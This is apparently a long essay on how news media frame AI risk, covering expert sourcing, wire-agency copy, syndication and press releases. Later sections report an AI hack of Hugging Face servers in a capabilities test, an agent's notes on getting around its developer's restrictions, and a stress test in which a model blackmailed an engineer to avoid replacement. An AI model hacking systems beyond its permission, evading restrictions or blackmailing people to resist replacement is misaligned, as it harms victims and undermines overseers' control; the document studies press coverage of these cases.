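The content of coverage varies with who is speaking. Business people were linked to talk of economic consequences, politicians to regulation and public responsibility, and scientists to uncertainty and to a frame that presents AI as either a salvation or a catastrophe. Speakers from civil society were the most critical, while politicians and business people were the most euphoric. Vicsek and colleagues also found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But the topic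 could also determine the speaker, since a reporter who has already decided to write about regulation will call a politician.

In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) also examined whom *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* quoted, and whom they held responsible. The newspapers attributed responsibility for causing and solving ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. Cause and remedy are two of Entman's four functions, and a count of speakers leaves them out, since a story can quote ten company executives and still present fixing the problem as everybody's job.

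A few company heads also get most of the media attention paid to AI leaders. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that in 12,000 articles from 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk received 27 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a company that presents itself as putting safety first, received 4 percent. These figures measure attention, so they include articles that attack Altman or Musk as well as those that quote them.

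### The word "expert"

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories of the extinction statement "Top AI Scientists". The BBC's headline called them "experts", and Roose (2023), in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, called them "industry leaders". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, so each label was true of some of them. But "scientists" suggests people who have studied the matter, while "industry leaders" gives readers a reason to wonder what the signatories stand to gain.

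Many signatories could have been given either label, because university AI researchers often also work for companies. To find out whether such ties matter to the press, the Reuters Institute counted how often 114 major news outlets in Britain and the United States had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in each country. The 16 percent of specialists with an industry affiliation received 64.8 percent of the mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 specialists received no mentions. In each country, the ten most mentioned specialists received at least 70 percent of the mentions.

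The number of citations did not predict the number of mentions, but industry affiliation did. In the researchers' statistical model, scholars with company ties received about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, with a large margin of error. These numbers are probably a poor measure of how much a company job adds to someone's fame because, as the researchers point out, companies may hire people who are already famous. Everyone in the sample was also among the most cited in the field, so the lack of a link with citations does not show that reporters would be equally willing to quote an obscure researcher.

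Barakat thinks the word "expert" favours insiders. In the articles she studied, the experts on what a technology could do typically came from the industry. The *Times* quoted academics and campaigners less often and usually cast them as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. One article called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert", which she reads as a hint that the real experts are inside the industry. Another reported that "civil society groups and academics warn" about lost jobs and disinformation, but didn't name any of them.

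The unnamed groups are a good example, because a reader can't look up their arguments or judge their credentials. The "outside expert" is a weaker example, because reporters often use "outside" to mean that someone has no stake in the matter, and many readers would trust that person more. Barakat's evidence here is a handful of passages, so it shows that the pattern exists at the *Times* but not how common it is.

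Opinion pages work differently because writers usually approach the newspaper. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and NGOs 10. Academics and people from companies co-wrote the other four. Only 11 articles made long-term or existential risk part of their main argument. Academics wrote eight of these, and politicians and NGOs wrote none.

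None of the computer scientists among the academics wrote about long-term risk either. They nearly all wrote about short-term risks. The long-term warnings came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and a single mathematician wrote four of them. In English-language news at the time, the best-known people giving such warnings were computer scientists. So the link between a field and a frame is not fixed, and in a country the size of Sweden one persistent professor can keep a frame in the newspapers. (One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 articles, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. Her colleagues coded both.)

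### Freezing out

A small circle of experts can also keep an argument from starting. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) asked why AI caused so little controversy in the Canadian press when researchers and policymakers were arguing about it elsewhere. They interviewed French- and English-speaking journalists and used a program to sort articles from five major newspapers by topic. They concluded that routine dealings between journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments cooled the debate and promoted Canada's AI industry, a process they call "freezing out."

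*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023), by the same researchers, describes how this works in Canada. The country launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and has committed more than a billion dollars of public money. Leading researchers hold or have held senior positions in the organisations that distribute some of this money and encourage businesses to adopt AI. Many also work at both publicly funded laboratories and companies such as Meta. Reporters who call them for a scientific explanation are therefore also speaking to people with a stake in the national project. Newspapers have little space for technical detail, so the conversation turns to what AI will do for Canada. The government says much the same, and reporters who hear no disagreement from anyone important have no controversy to write about.

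This can happen without anyone suppressing a story, and indexing would predict it for a period when the insiders mostly agreed. Between 2012 and 2021, Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The critic mentioned most often was Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, a physicist who did not study the effects of AI on workers or minorities. Social scientists hardly appeared. Bengio's lead is large, though some of his mentions must come from news about him, such as the Turing Award.

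In 2023, Bengio signed both the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and the extinction statement. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the press's favourite experts promote AI. Dandurand and colleagues reply that the pause letter was also promotion. In their view, it drew attention to a distant future and away from documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers, and it advertised "responsible" AI as the alternative. They may be right about its effect, but if both enthusiasm and alarm count as hype, it is hard to see what an insider could say that would count against the theory. Indexing offers a simpler explanation, that the subject became more controversial because the insiders had split. The Canadian newspaper data can't be used to test this explanation because they end in 2021.

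### Ten reactions on one page

Reporters could easily find someone to respond to the extinction statement. The Science Media Centre, a British press office, collects scientists' comments on news stories and gives them to journalists. This is an information subsidy, although the source is not trying to sell anything. The Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* contains comments from ten academics, most of whom doubted the danger of extinction or thought other risks deserved more attention.

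Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at Sheffield, saw "no existential threat or any evidence for one" and pointed to biased systems in policing and job interviews. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the claims from big technology companies a distraction from their own decisions. Nello Cristianini of Bath complained that the statement did not describe any route to extinction. Andrew Rogoyski of Surrey thought the threat could be real but worried more about a sudden economic shock as AI displaced jobs. On the other side, Martyn Thomas of Gresham College thought it prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat to our existence, and said nothing could be done to prevent it.

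So the page offered several complete frames. Sharkey's comment gave reporters a story about present harms, Aitken's one about corporate responsibility, Rogoyski's one about jobs, and Thomas's one about loss of control. Ready-made quotes therefore don't have to narrow coverage. A newspaper that used only the press release and this page would have had critics as well as signatories. The centre had also asked the academics to declare their interests, and eight of the ten did.

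But every newsroom had access to the same ten comments, and the short, sharp ones are easiest to fit into a story. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London said that the risk of extinction should be discussed and mitigated, but that human misuse of AI was the more severe and immediate risk. Her view is hard to use in an article that needs one person for and one against. The format also makes academics answer somebody else's claim. Barakat found that they look like sceptics in the news, which may be partly because journalists asked them to react to a warning instead of asking what worried them.

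### Expertise or access?

A good reply to the complaint about insiders is that they know things nobody else knows. A Canadian journalist made this point to Dandurand and colleagues by asking who could be better placed to discuss AI than the people building it. Outsiders can't test a model that a company has not released. Insiders also make many of the decisions, so their beliefs are news even when they are wrong. Bennett himself thinks it is generally reasonable to give officials a privileged voice, except when official debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or when officials may have behaved improperly.

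A defender of outside sources might argue, with some justification, that developers' expertise doesn't cover every part of a frame. Someone who trained a model may be the best person to explain why it ignored an order to stop, but that doesn't make them an authority on who should pay for a blackout, how fast displaced workers find new jobs, or whether the law should change. Their knowledge is mostly about the problem and its technical cause, and much less about the moral judgement and the remedy.

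To test whether reporters quote insiders for their expertise or because they have access to them, researchers could record the subject of every quote as well as the speaker's employer. If reporters call insiders for their knowledge, insiders should supply a large share of the quotes about what models can do and a much smaller share of those about employment, law and ethics. If their share is high on every subject, reporters are probably calling them because they are famous or easy to reach.

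Researchers could also track press mentions of individual academics over time. If mentions of a scholar jump soon after a company hires them, while their research continues much as before, the likely reason is the company's name or its press office. If the mentions rose before the move, the company hired someone who was already well known. Researchers can't separate these two cases using the Reuters Institute's totals, but they could with dated articles. Mentions may also rise after the move because the scholar has gained access to unreleased systems and has more to tell reporters. Comparing quotes about those systems with quotes about everything else would help test that explanation.

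A third test would be to collect dated predictions about AI from the people reporters call most often and from equally qualified people they rarely call, then check which group was more accurate. Insiders should predict the next year's products more accurately, but it is much less obvious that they would do so for AI's effects on society.

This requires far more labelling than a few people can do by hand. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* describes a tool that automatically extracts quotes from news stories. Its developers are checking the tool against articles on Afghanistan that a researcher labelled by hand. Such a tool would have to determine who is speaking and about what, since the program Zai and colleagues used wrongly identified politicians as the leading voices on AI.

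## How much of the news is agency copy, and what does that do to AI stories?

When a news agency reporter has time for two phone calls, her choice of whom to call can shape coverage in many outlets. Every outlet that buys the agency's service can publish her article, often within minutes and without changing a word. This is the simplest reason outlets might describe an AI danger in identical language, and researchers can check it by comparing texts.

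### One hack, many pages

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that some of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a test of their hacking skills. That evening, AP published *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* by its technology writer Matt O'Brien (2026), which gave the two companies' accounts in a few hundred words and quoted nobody else. The copy on Netscape's news page has a time stamp of 7.44 p.m. and AP's copyright notice. By the next day, the television station ABC7 Los Angeles had run the story under the same headline, with O'Brien's byline and AP's logo.

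Other sites rewrote the news. In *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own*, Maxwell (2026) covered it for the San Francisco site SFist. The headline was nearly the same as AP's, but the story credited CBS News. If CBS was running AP's copy, SFist's readers could not have known. Maxwell also reported near the top that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards before the test, which O'Brien's first story had not mentioned.

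On 22 July, AP sent out a longer follow-up that reported the reduced safeguards and quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to describing the hack as an AI acting on its own. He said that switching off safeguards is "a human decision" and that this description takes some pressure off the company. A site that ran only AP's first story gave its readers just one explanation for the hack, that a machine had acted by itself.

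The follow-up appeared under at least three headlines. The Long Island paper *Newsday* published it under AP's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and the page's keywords include "Wires bot", which suggests that software posted it. WJCT, a public radio station in Florida, got it through NPR and changed "going rogue" to "gone rogue". In Kansas, the Salina Post and the JC Post published it in the same minute, with the same post number, as "Unprecedented: AI technology acted on its own in hack of another company". The Kansas headline changes the frame by stating as fact a claim that AP's headline attributes to OpenAI. The agency's text below it is unchanged and includes Cools disputing the claim.

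Newspapers also sell their stories. *The Spokesman-Review*, in Spokane, reprinted The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The website Jewish World Review reprinted another *Post* story, *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (De Vynck, 2026), and added a line above the headline asking whether HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had become real.

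But local editors were not the only source of the science fiction, because AP's own copy used it too. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) began by comparing the hack to science fiction. It later quoted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who called the hack a warning shot against making the models smarter. This is the loss-of-control frame, with a problem, a cause and a remedy. Three days later, AP released a feature, published by ABC7 San Francisco, about "Skynet Day", which is named after the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

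ABC News put the "broke free" story in a section of its site for agency copy, but the page's metadata lists ABC News as the author and copyright holder. A program that relied on the metadata would count the story as ABC's own reporting.

### What the Cardiff researchers counted

*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University, is the best-known measurement of how much newspapers depend on agency copy. The researchers studied 2,207 domestic stories from two weeks in spring 2006 in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Times*, *The Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail*. For each story, they searched for agency copy or earlier coverage on the same subject and judged how much of the story came from it. Thirty percent of the stories replicated such material almost entirely, and another 19 percent relied mostly on it. Only 25 percent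 showed no sign of it.

These figures cover "wires/other media", a category that includes facts lifted from rival papers, though people often quote them as the share of news that comes from agencies. Agencies probably account for most of the category, since about 47 percent of the stories repeated at least some copy from the Press Association, Britain's national agency, while 11 percent repeated material from other media.

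Readers could hardly have guessed any of this, because the papers credited an agency in 1 percent of stories and named one of their own journalists in 72 percent. For example, a front-page *Telegraph* story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium carried a reporter's name, although most of its key facts and quotations were in the previous day's Press Association copy and the rest had appeared in two other newspapers.

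Lewis and colleagues blame workload. The number of journalists at the national papers had stayed roughly level for twenty years, but each was producing about three times as much copy. The agency's reporters described writing up to ten stories a day, which left them dependent on ready-made material too, including press releases.

Broadcasters relied less on agencies and other media, with 27 percent of 402 items drawing wholly or mainly on them. About a quarter of the newspaper items were news in brief, which are so short that nobody would expect a reporter to make calls for them.

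### How software finds a copy

The Cardiff sample covers two weeks because hand coding is slow. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) used software to compare 247,161 Dutch news articles from the whole of 2014 with all 119,452 items that the national agency, ANP, released that year.

The software first checks whether two texts use the same vocabulary. It turns each text into a list of word weights, ignoring word order and common words such as "the". A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that text and rare elsewhere, so in a story about the July hack "Hugging" would weigh far more than "company". For two lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

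*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Boumans and colleagues counted an article as agency-based if it scored at least 0.65 against an ANP item from the same day or the two days before. They chose this threshold after reading hundreds of pairs, and at that level most of the content was identical.

A second measure estimates how much work the newsroom did. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The score, which they call the churnalism index, is

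1 − [distance − (agency length − article length)] / article length.

Suppose an agency sends out 300 words, and a website cuts the last 100 and changes ten of the remaining 200. The distance between the two texts is 110 words. The formula subtracts the 100 deleted words, because shortening a text adds nothing to it, and divides the remaining 10 by the article's 200 words to get 0.05. The index is therefore 0.95, which means the article is almost entirely agency copy.

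By these measures, 48 percent of the articles came from ANP. The average was 23 percent in print and 68 percent online. In print, the share was 12 percent for the popular *De Telegraaf*, 16 percent for the quality paper *de Volkskrant* and 48 percent for the free paper *Metro*. The news site Nu.nl took 75 percent of its articles from the agency, although it rewrote them more than the other websites did. The average agency-based article online scored 0.87 on the index, which typically means someone had shortened the text and changed a word or two.

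The overall figure depends heavily on the share of articles from websites, which was almost 70 percent. For *de Volkskrant* and *De Telegraaf*, the online sample also left out everything behind a paywall, where a newspaper is likely to keep its own reporting. On the other hand, the high threshold misses articles that borrowed only a few paragraphs from ANP.

### Why the figures disagree

Nicholls (2019) got a much lower figure for British and American news sites in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*. He collected about 163,000 articles from April and May 2017, along with 125,508 items from AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and the Press Association. He then looked for matching sequences of seven words. He attributed 27.3 percent of the text to the agencies and 70.1 percent to the sites themselves. Only 1.1 percent was unexplained overlap between sites.

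This figure is a share of text, whereas the Cardiff and Dutch figures are shares of stories. A site that published one original feature of 1,000 words and four agency items of 250 words each would get 80 percent of its stories but only 50 percent of its text from agencies.

Matching sequences of words also misses a thorough rewrite. A 30-word sentence contains 24 overlapping seven-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle breaks seven of them and leaves 17, so the program still detects the copy. Changing every seventh word breaks all 24, even though about six-sevenths of the words are the same. Cosine similarity would easily detect that copy. A human coder could recognise the facts and quotations even if every sentence had been reworded, but might wrongly attribute the story to the agency when two reporters had attended the same press conference.

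Nicholls found far less hidden copying than the Cardiff researchers did. Most of the heavily used agency text was credited, and 90 percent of the articles without a credit contained no more than 13 percent agency text. AP's copyright notice alone appeared in more than 17,000 articles, over a tenth of the total. The Dutch outlets also credited ANP most of the time, except for *De Telegraaf*, which never did. Missing credits therefore seem to reflect the habits of particular newsrooms, and perhaps of print in 2006, more than the nature of agency news.

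The most recent of these studies, *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025), covers a single story, the reform of Latvian local government in 2019 and 2020. It compared 1,318 articles on Latvian news sites with the output of LETA, the country's only national agency. Šķestere reports that the agency prompted 47 percent of the articles and 37 percent were almost word-for-word copies. Her cosine threshold was 0.5, lower than the Dutch one. When she checked 60 pairs herself, a score above 0.5 meant that both texts described the same event, and partial copies became common only above 0.6. Some of the 47 percent may therefore be independent reports of the same meeting or vote, so the 37 percent is the safer figure.

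The British, Dutch and Latvian totals (49, 48 and 47 percent) are close mostly by coincidence. They are based on different definitions and different kinds of outlet, and the Latvian figure covers only one political controversy.

In Šķestere's interviews with editors, LETA's editor-in-chief said, "We will not ask all parties for their opinion on some issue." LETA publishes each piece as it is ready and leaves its customers to assemble the full picture. This arrangement makes sense if the customers do their part, but the editor of Tvnet, one of the heaviest users, said that his staff edit most agency stories that go on the front page and leave the less important ones as they are. A site that copied only AP's first story on the July hack would have presented a partial account as complete.

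None of these four studies covers news about AI, and the newest data are from July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so we can't use them to estimate what share of AI risk stories is agency copy. The share could be higher than for other news, because AI is technical and its main companies are in a few cities, which leaves small newsrooms little chance of reporting on it themselves. It could also be lower, because AI is a prestigious subject and large papers employ their own specialists to cover it.

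Measuring how much AI news is agency copy would require a suitable archive. Boumans and colleagues describe earlier research in which LexisNexis lacked at least half of the stories in major American newspapers, because licensing agreements let it hold each agency story only once. Counting AI stories in such an archive would make coverage look more varied than it was. Counting web links has the opposite problem, because it includes every copy.

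### A hundred stories, three or four accounts

Suppose a search finds 100 stories about one AI warning. Fifty are based on one agency's text, 20 are based on a second agency's, and the other 30 are independent. The stories have 32 origins, but calling them 32 accounts would be misleading because half of them are the same story.

The effective number of accounts corrects for this. It is the number of equally common independent origins that would give the same concentration. Square each origin's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

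1 / (0.5² + 0.2² + 30 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.293 ≈ 3.4

The 0.293 is the chance that two stories drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, have the same origin. The figure would be about the same if three or four reporters had each supplied an equal share of the 100 stories.

| Origin of the 100 stories | Effective number of accounts |
|---|---|
| 100 independent | 100 |
| 20 from one agency, 80 independent | 20.8 |
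| 35 from each of two agencies, 30 independent | 4.0 |
| 50 from one agency, 20 from another, 30 independent | 3.4 |
| 70 from one agency, 30 independent | 2.0 |
| 100 from one agency | 1 |

The largest agency dominates the result. In the original example, the 30 independent stories contribute only 0.003 of the 0.293. This weighting is reasonable for a reader who comes across a story at random, but it understates the choice available to one who looks for a second opinion.

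Counting readers instead of stories can change the effective number a lot. If the first agency's 50 stories are on small sites with 20 percent of the audience, the second agency's 20 have 10 percent, and the 30 independent stories share the remaining 70 percent equally, the effective number rises to about 15. The result also depends on what counts as one origin. O'Brien's two stories about the hack, for example, have the same author and share some facts but differ on who was to blame.

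A low number of accounts also doesn't prove that the range of frames was narrow, because one long agency story can contain two or three competing frames, as the follow-up did. Even 30 independent reporters may all choose the same frame.

### One column on eight sites

Opinion columns spread in much the same way, through syndicates, which sell a writer's work to many publications. On 21 September 2026, the Michigan newspapers The Mining Journal and The Alpena News published *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026), as did the Times Republican in Iowa, whose website loads its pictures from the same store as theirs. The column had been on Townhall, The Patriot Post, PJ Media, WorldNetDaily and Jewish World Review since 18 September. Because all eight pages carry the same column, their effective number of accounts is one.

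*The Alpena News* seems not to have edited the text closely, since the syndicate's typesetting instructions are still in it. In a passage about how not to market a product, the word "not" appears as "(SET ITAL)not(END ITAL)".

The columnist, Josh Hammer, argues that fear of AI is a baseless moral panic, comparable to the Salem witch trials, and praises President Trump for calling it a hoax. His argument is close to the opposite of the loss-of-control frame. Syndication multiplies whatever editors buy, which in this case was an attack on the alarm. A researcher who counted headlines containing "AI" and "panic" that week could easily have mistaken the column for more alarm.

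Most people in Marquette or Alpena probably didn't notice the repetition, because few of them read both towns' papers. They saw one signed column, which *The Mining Journal* labelled as the work of a syndicated columnist. The loss of variety is national, since eight publications ran the same opinion, and it affects anyone who counts outlets to gauge what the press thinks. The Patriot Post was one of the five websites that supplied nearly all the right-biased articles in the six-country count of AI risks by Allaham and colleagues. Some of the views that such a count attributes to a site may have come from a syndicate.

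### What the agencies add

The Salina Post serves a small city in Kansas. Through AP, its readers got a technology specialist's account of the Hugging Face hack, which included a critic of OpenAI's version. Without AP, it would probably have had no report, or a hurried rewrite of somebody else's. The editor of Tvnet told Šķestere that commercial media would find it very hard to work without an agency. Boumans and colleagues worry about the effect on diversity, but they also call agencies high-quality sources that perform a public service. Nicholls points out that the service exists so that outlets can publish credited agency copy.

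An agency can also spread better habits through the same channels. AP publishes a stylebook that many American newsrooms follow, and it first added guidance on AI in August 2023. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced the change and advised journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. AP's wire story about its AI rules, which mentioned the new stylebook chapter, ran in Fortune (2023), Hong Kong's South China Morning Post and the Nepalese site Setopati. The Hong Kong and Nepalese versions of the sentence quoting AP's vice president for standards differ by one hyphen.

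In September 2026, AP repeated the advice more bluntly: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It said journalists should instead explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Columbia Journalism Review quoted the warning in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), a column by Anika Collier Navaroli, who had lost count of the stories about AI agents "going rogue". She thinks reporters who borrow this language from AI companies help hide the companies' responsibility for their products.

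The advice does not settle every case. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the stylebook's 2026 edition describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously. So a reporter could defend "acted on its own" as a plain description of software that took steps nobody had specified. "Rogue" is harder to defend, because it suggests a will that has turned against its owner. Besides Cools, AP's follow-up cited experts who saw danger in how cleverly the models had caused problems with little human direction.

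AP's style rule against giving AI human characteristics was almost three years old when its reporters wrote that rogue models had broken free and that the technology had apparently "decided on its own" to attack Hugging Face. Barbara Ortutay, one of those reporters, wrote more carefully after the September warning. In *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, Ortutay (2026) writes that the systems "appeared to" evade instructions, and in the third paragraph she reports the view that many of the incidents were security lapses by the companies. Her next sentence still mentions fears that bots could "work toward their own agenda". One article is too little to show that the warning changed anything, and the timeline might have been more cautious anyway because it covers more incidents than the July story.

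A careful version of an agency story can reach as many sites as a careless one, and just as fast. The follow-up with Cools's objection was on sites in New York, Florida and Kansas within two days of the first story. But a correction has to reach the people who read the original, and an outlet that ran the first story doesn't have to run the second. Software that publishes AP's feed may replace an old version when AP sends a new one, but an editor who pasted the text in by hand has to notice the change and copy it over. AP also has no control over headlines that outlets write themselves.

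## How does a company's report become a headline?

AP's first story on the Hugging Face hack contained only the two companies' accounts, so the companies had done most of the reporting before AP began. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy called this kind of help an "information subsidy" in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). He argued that because gathering information takes time and money, reporters on tight budgets use more of what a source gives them for free, even if they don't trust that source more than before.

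Suppose the supplier in the invented blackout publishes a three-page report at noon on Sunday. Its engineers explain that the order to stop never reached the second copy of the program, but they don't mention that the company's own testers had found the fault two months earlier. The reporter with the two o'clock deadline can read the report in ten minutes. To check it, she would need the supplier's logs, someone who can interpret them and probably a week, and her rivals won't wait that long. So she writes "the company said" in front of each claim and files a story that is accurate but leaves out the testers' earlier discovery.

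A company's report is so useful to a reporter because the subject is technical, the story is urgent, and someone else holds the evidence. Her lack of access to the evidence probably matters most, since a city budget is technical too, but she could look it up.

### One article in ten

Estimates of how much news starts with such material vary widely. Schafraad's *Reconsidering churnalism* cites studies in which 20 to 70 percent of domestic news drew partly or entirely on information subsidies. Jelle Boumans, who led the Dutch study of agency copy, found a much lower share in *Subsidizing the news* (2018). He used software to trace 4,455 press releases from companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) into Dutch newspapers and agency news over ten years. About one in ten newspaper articles originated in a release, as did a slightly higher share of the agency's items. Neither the papers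 nor the agency routinely copied the text, and their reliance on releases didn't grow over the decade.

The Cardiff researchers who measured agency copy in British newspapers also found public relations material in 41 percent of the stories. In 19 percent, it supplied all or most of the story.

Much of the gap arises because the two studies searched in opposite directions. Boumans started with particular organisations' releases and looked for their traces in the news, so he couldn't find anyone else's. The Cardiff team started with the news and looked for promotional material from any source, including government and the police, and their 41 percent includes stories that drew on it only a little. The two figures also can't be percentages of the same thing, because Boumans's releases come to little more than one a day, too few to account for a tenth of everything Dutch newspapers print. His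 tenth must refer to a narrower set of stories, presumably those about the organisations themselves.

Neither study covers AI. Boumans's design is the better model for questions such as how many stories about OpenAI begin with an OpenAI announcement. His figure may not apply to OpenAI, though, because more reporters are waiting for its next blog post than for a Dutch insurer's.

In his thesis, *Outsourcing the news* (2016), Boumans found that NGOs were generally more successful than corporations at getting into the news. Dutch news sites take so much of their copy from the agency that a release used by one agency reporter can reach dozens of sites whose staff never saw the release. A program would record those sites as users of agency copy.

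### When reporters do more work

Schafraad asked what happens to a press release after a newsroom decides to use it. In 2012, 30 large Dutch companies issued about 820 releases. News outlets used 220 of them in 784 articles. In about 84 percent of these articles, the journalist added something, such as new facts, a quotation or commentary, or worked the release into a broader story. The rest reprinted or rephrased the release.

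Journalists added more reporting to some kinds of release than to others. Schafraad scored each release on a five-point scale for features such as controversy, meaning that the release itself presented opposing views. Each step up in controversy raised the odds of added reporting by about 80 percent, and controversy was the only one of these features that led journalists to consult more sources. Each step up in surprise cut the odds of added reporting by about 40 percent, probably because surprising news goes stale quickly. The odds were about 60 percent lower online than in print, and they were higher when the outlet took longer to publish. Journalists consulted fewer extra sources when a release cited powerful people, and Schafraad suspects this is because they regard top managers as reliable enough not to check.

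These features explain only about a fifth of the variation, and the releases came from ordinary Dutch businesses. Still, an AI company's announcement of something alarming is surprising, has powerful people behind it and goes online within the hour, all of which predict thin reporting. The announcement itself often isn't controversial, despite its controversial subject. OpenAI's July post on the hack quoted only one outsider, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, who thanked the company for its collaboration. AP's coverage fits the pattern. It carried the companies' statements on the first evening and included researchers who disagreed with each other on the second day.

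### Where the exaggeration starts

Reporters who stay close to a press release may still make it sound more dramatic than it was. The best evidence on this comes from health news. The psychologist Petroc Sumner and colleagues, a different team at Cardiff University, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories about them. Their paper, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, appeared in 2014. The table gives their results as percentages.

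| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that went beyond the paper's | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Animal results applied to people | 36 | 86 | 10 |

Much of what looks like journalists' hype is already in the press releases that universities send them. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since some findings are easy to overstate, and a press officer and a reporter may each do so independently.

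*Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a later randomised trial by Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues, tested this on 312 releases from nine press offices. For some releases, chosen at random, the researchers proposed a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, or both. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of cases when the researchers had proposed a matching claim, and in 52 percent when they hadn't. The effect was small partly because press officers were free to ignore the proposals. Sorting the releases by whether their final wording matched the evidence gives a much bigger difference, 60 percent against 32, but that comparison is no longer randomised.

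The finding about caveats is the more revealing one for AI. About 20 percent of news stories repeated a caveat when the press release contained one, but almost none added one when it didn't. Cautious releases also got about as much coverage as the others, so a press office can't easily justify leaving out caveats by saying the story wouldn't have run with them.

### What AI companies hand out

A university's press release summarises a paper that a sceptical reporter can read, and other scientists can repeat the work. An AI company, by contrast, announces a new model with a launch post and often a safety report, usually called a system card, which can exceed a hundred pages. The report describes tests that the company's staff designed, ran and scored, sometimes with outside help. Some of these tests are staged scenarios with characters and a crisis, and reporters quote these most because they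 already read like stories.

Companies also brief chosen reporters before a launch, on condition that they publish nothing until a set time. The extra time should improve the reporting, judging by Schafraad's results, but the company decides who gets it, and other reporters have to start later.

The Associated Press tells journalists not to quote company representatives about the power of their technology without a check on their claims, but outsiders often can't provide one. The main model behind the July hack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and after the hack the company deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off research access. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions at a media round table two days after the announcement because the investigation was still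 going on. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue, whose company was the victim, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them.

OpenAI did not fully control the story. Hugging Face had its own records and had disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts that people familiar with the matter told Reuters about notes an agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour, but it depended on access from OpenAI and came five weeks after the headlines.

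Safety reports are an unusual subsidy to reporters because much of their content embarrasses the company that pays for them. A company that looks for bad behaviour in its models and publishes what it finds may get a week of frightening headlines, while a competitor that never looks gets none. If reporters treat each disclosure as a scandal, companies could disclose less. Reporters could ask companies that haven't published findings for theirs, though I don't think they should be less critical of the findings that are published.

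### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report. One test put the model in a fictional company, where it learned that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge had a secret. It often threatened to reveal the secret. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, and they reported that it preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when those were available.

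A month later, Agence France-Presse sent out a feature headlined "AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators". It opened by describing the blackmail as something the model had done to an engineer, and explained only further down that such behaviour appeared when researchers deliberately tested models with extreme scenarios. The BBC's headline in May had been "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", which includes the trigger but not the fictional setting. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the American privacy group EPIC, quotes another headline, "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". That wording is fairly careful, since a test can show an ability, but it doesn't mention a test either.

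A stress test is meant to show what a system does under pressure, so the artificial setting doesn't make the result unimportant. The same is true of a crash test, but a headline about a car door flying off in one would normally include the word "test". When these headlines leave that word out, readers may think that a real engineer received a real threat. The system's lack of other options is harder to fit into a headline, but it belongs near the top of the story because it affects how often anyone should expect the behaviour elsewhere.

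### From "security incident" to "rogue"

OpenAI titled its first account of the July hack "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". In it, OpenAI (2026) explained that its staff had been measuring how well the models could hack, that they had reduced the models' safeguards to do so, and that the findings were preliminary.
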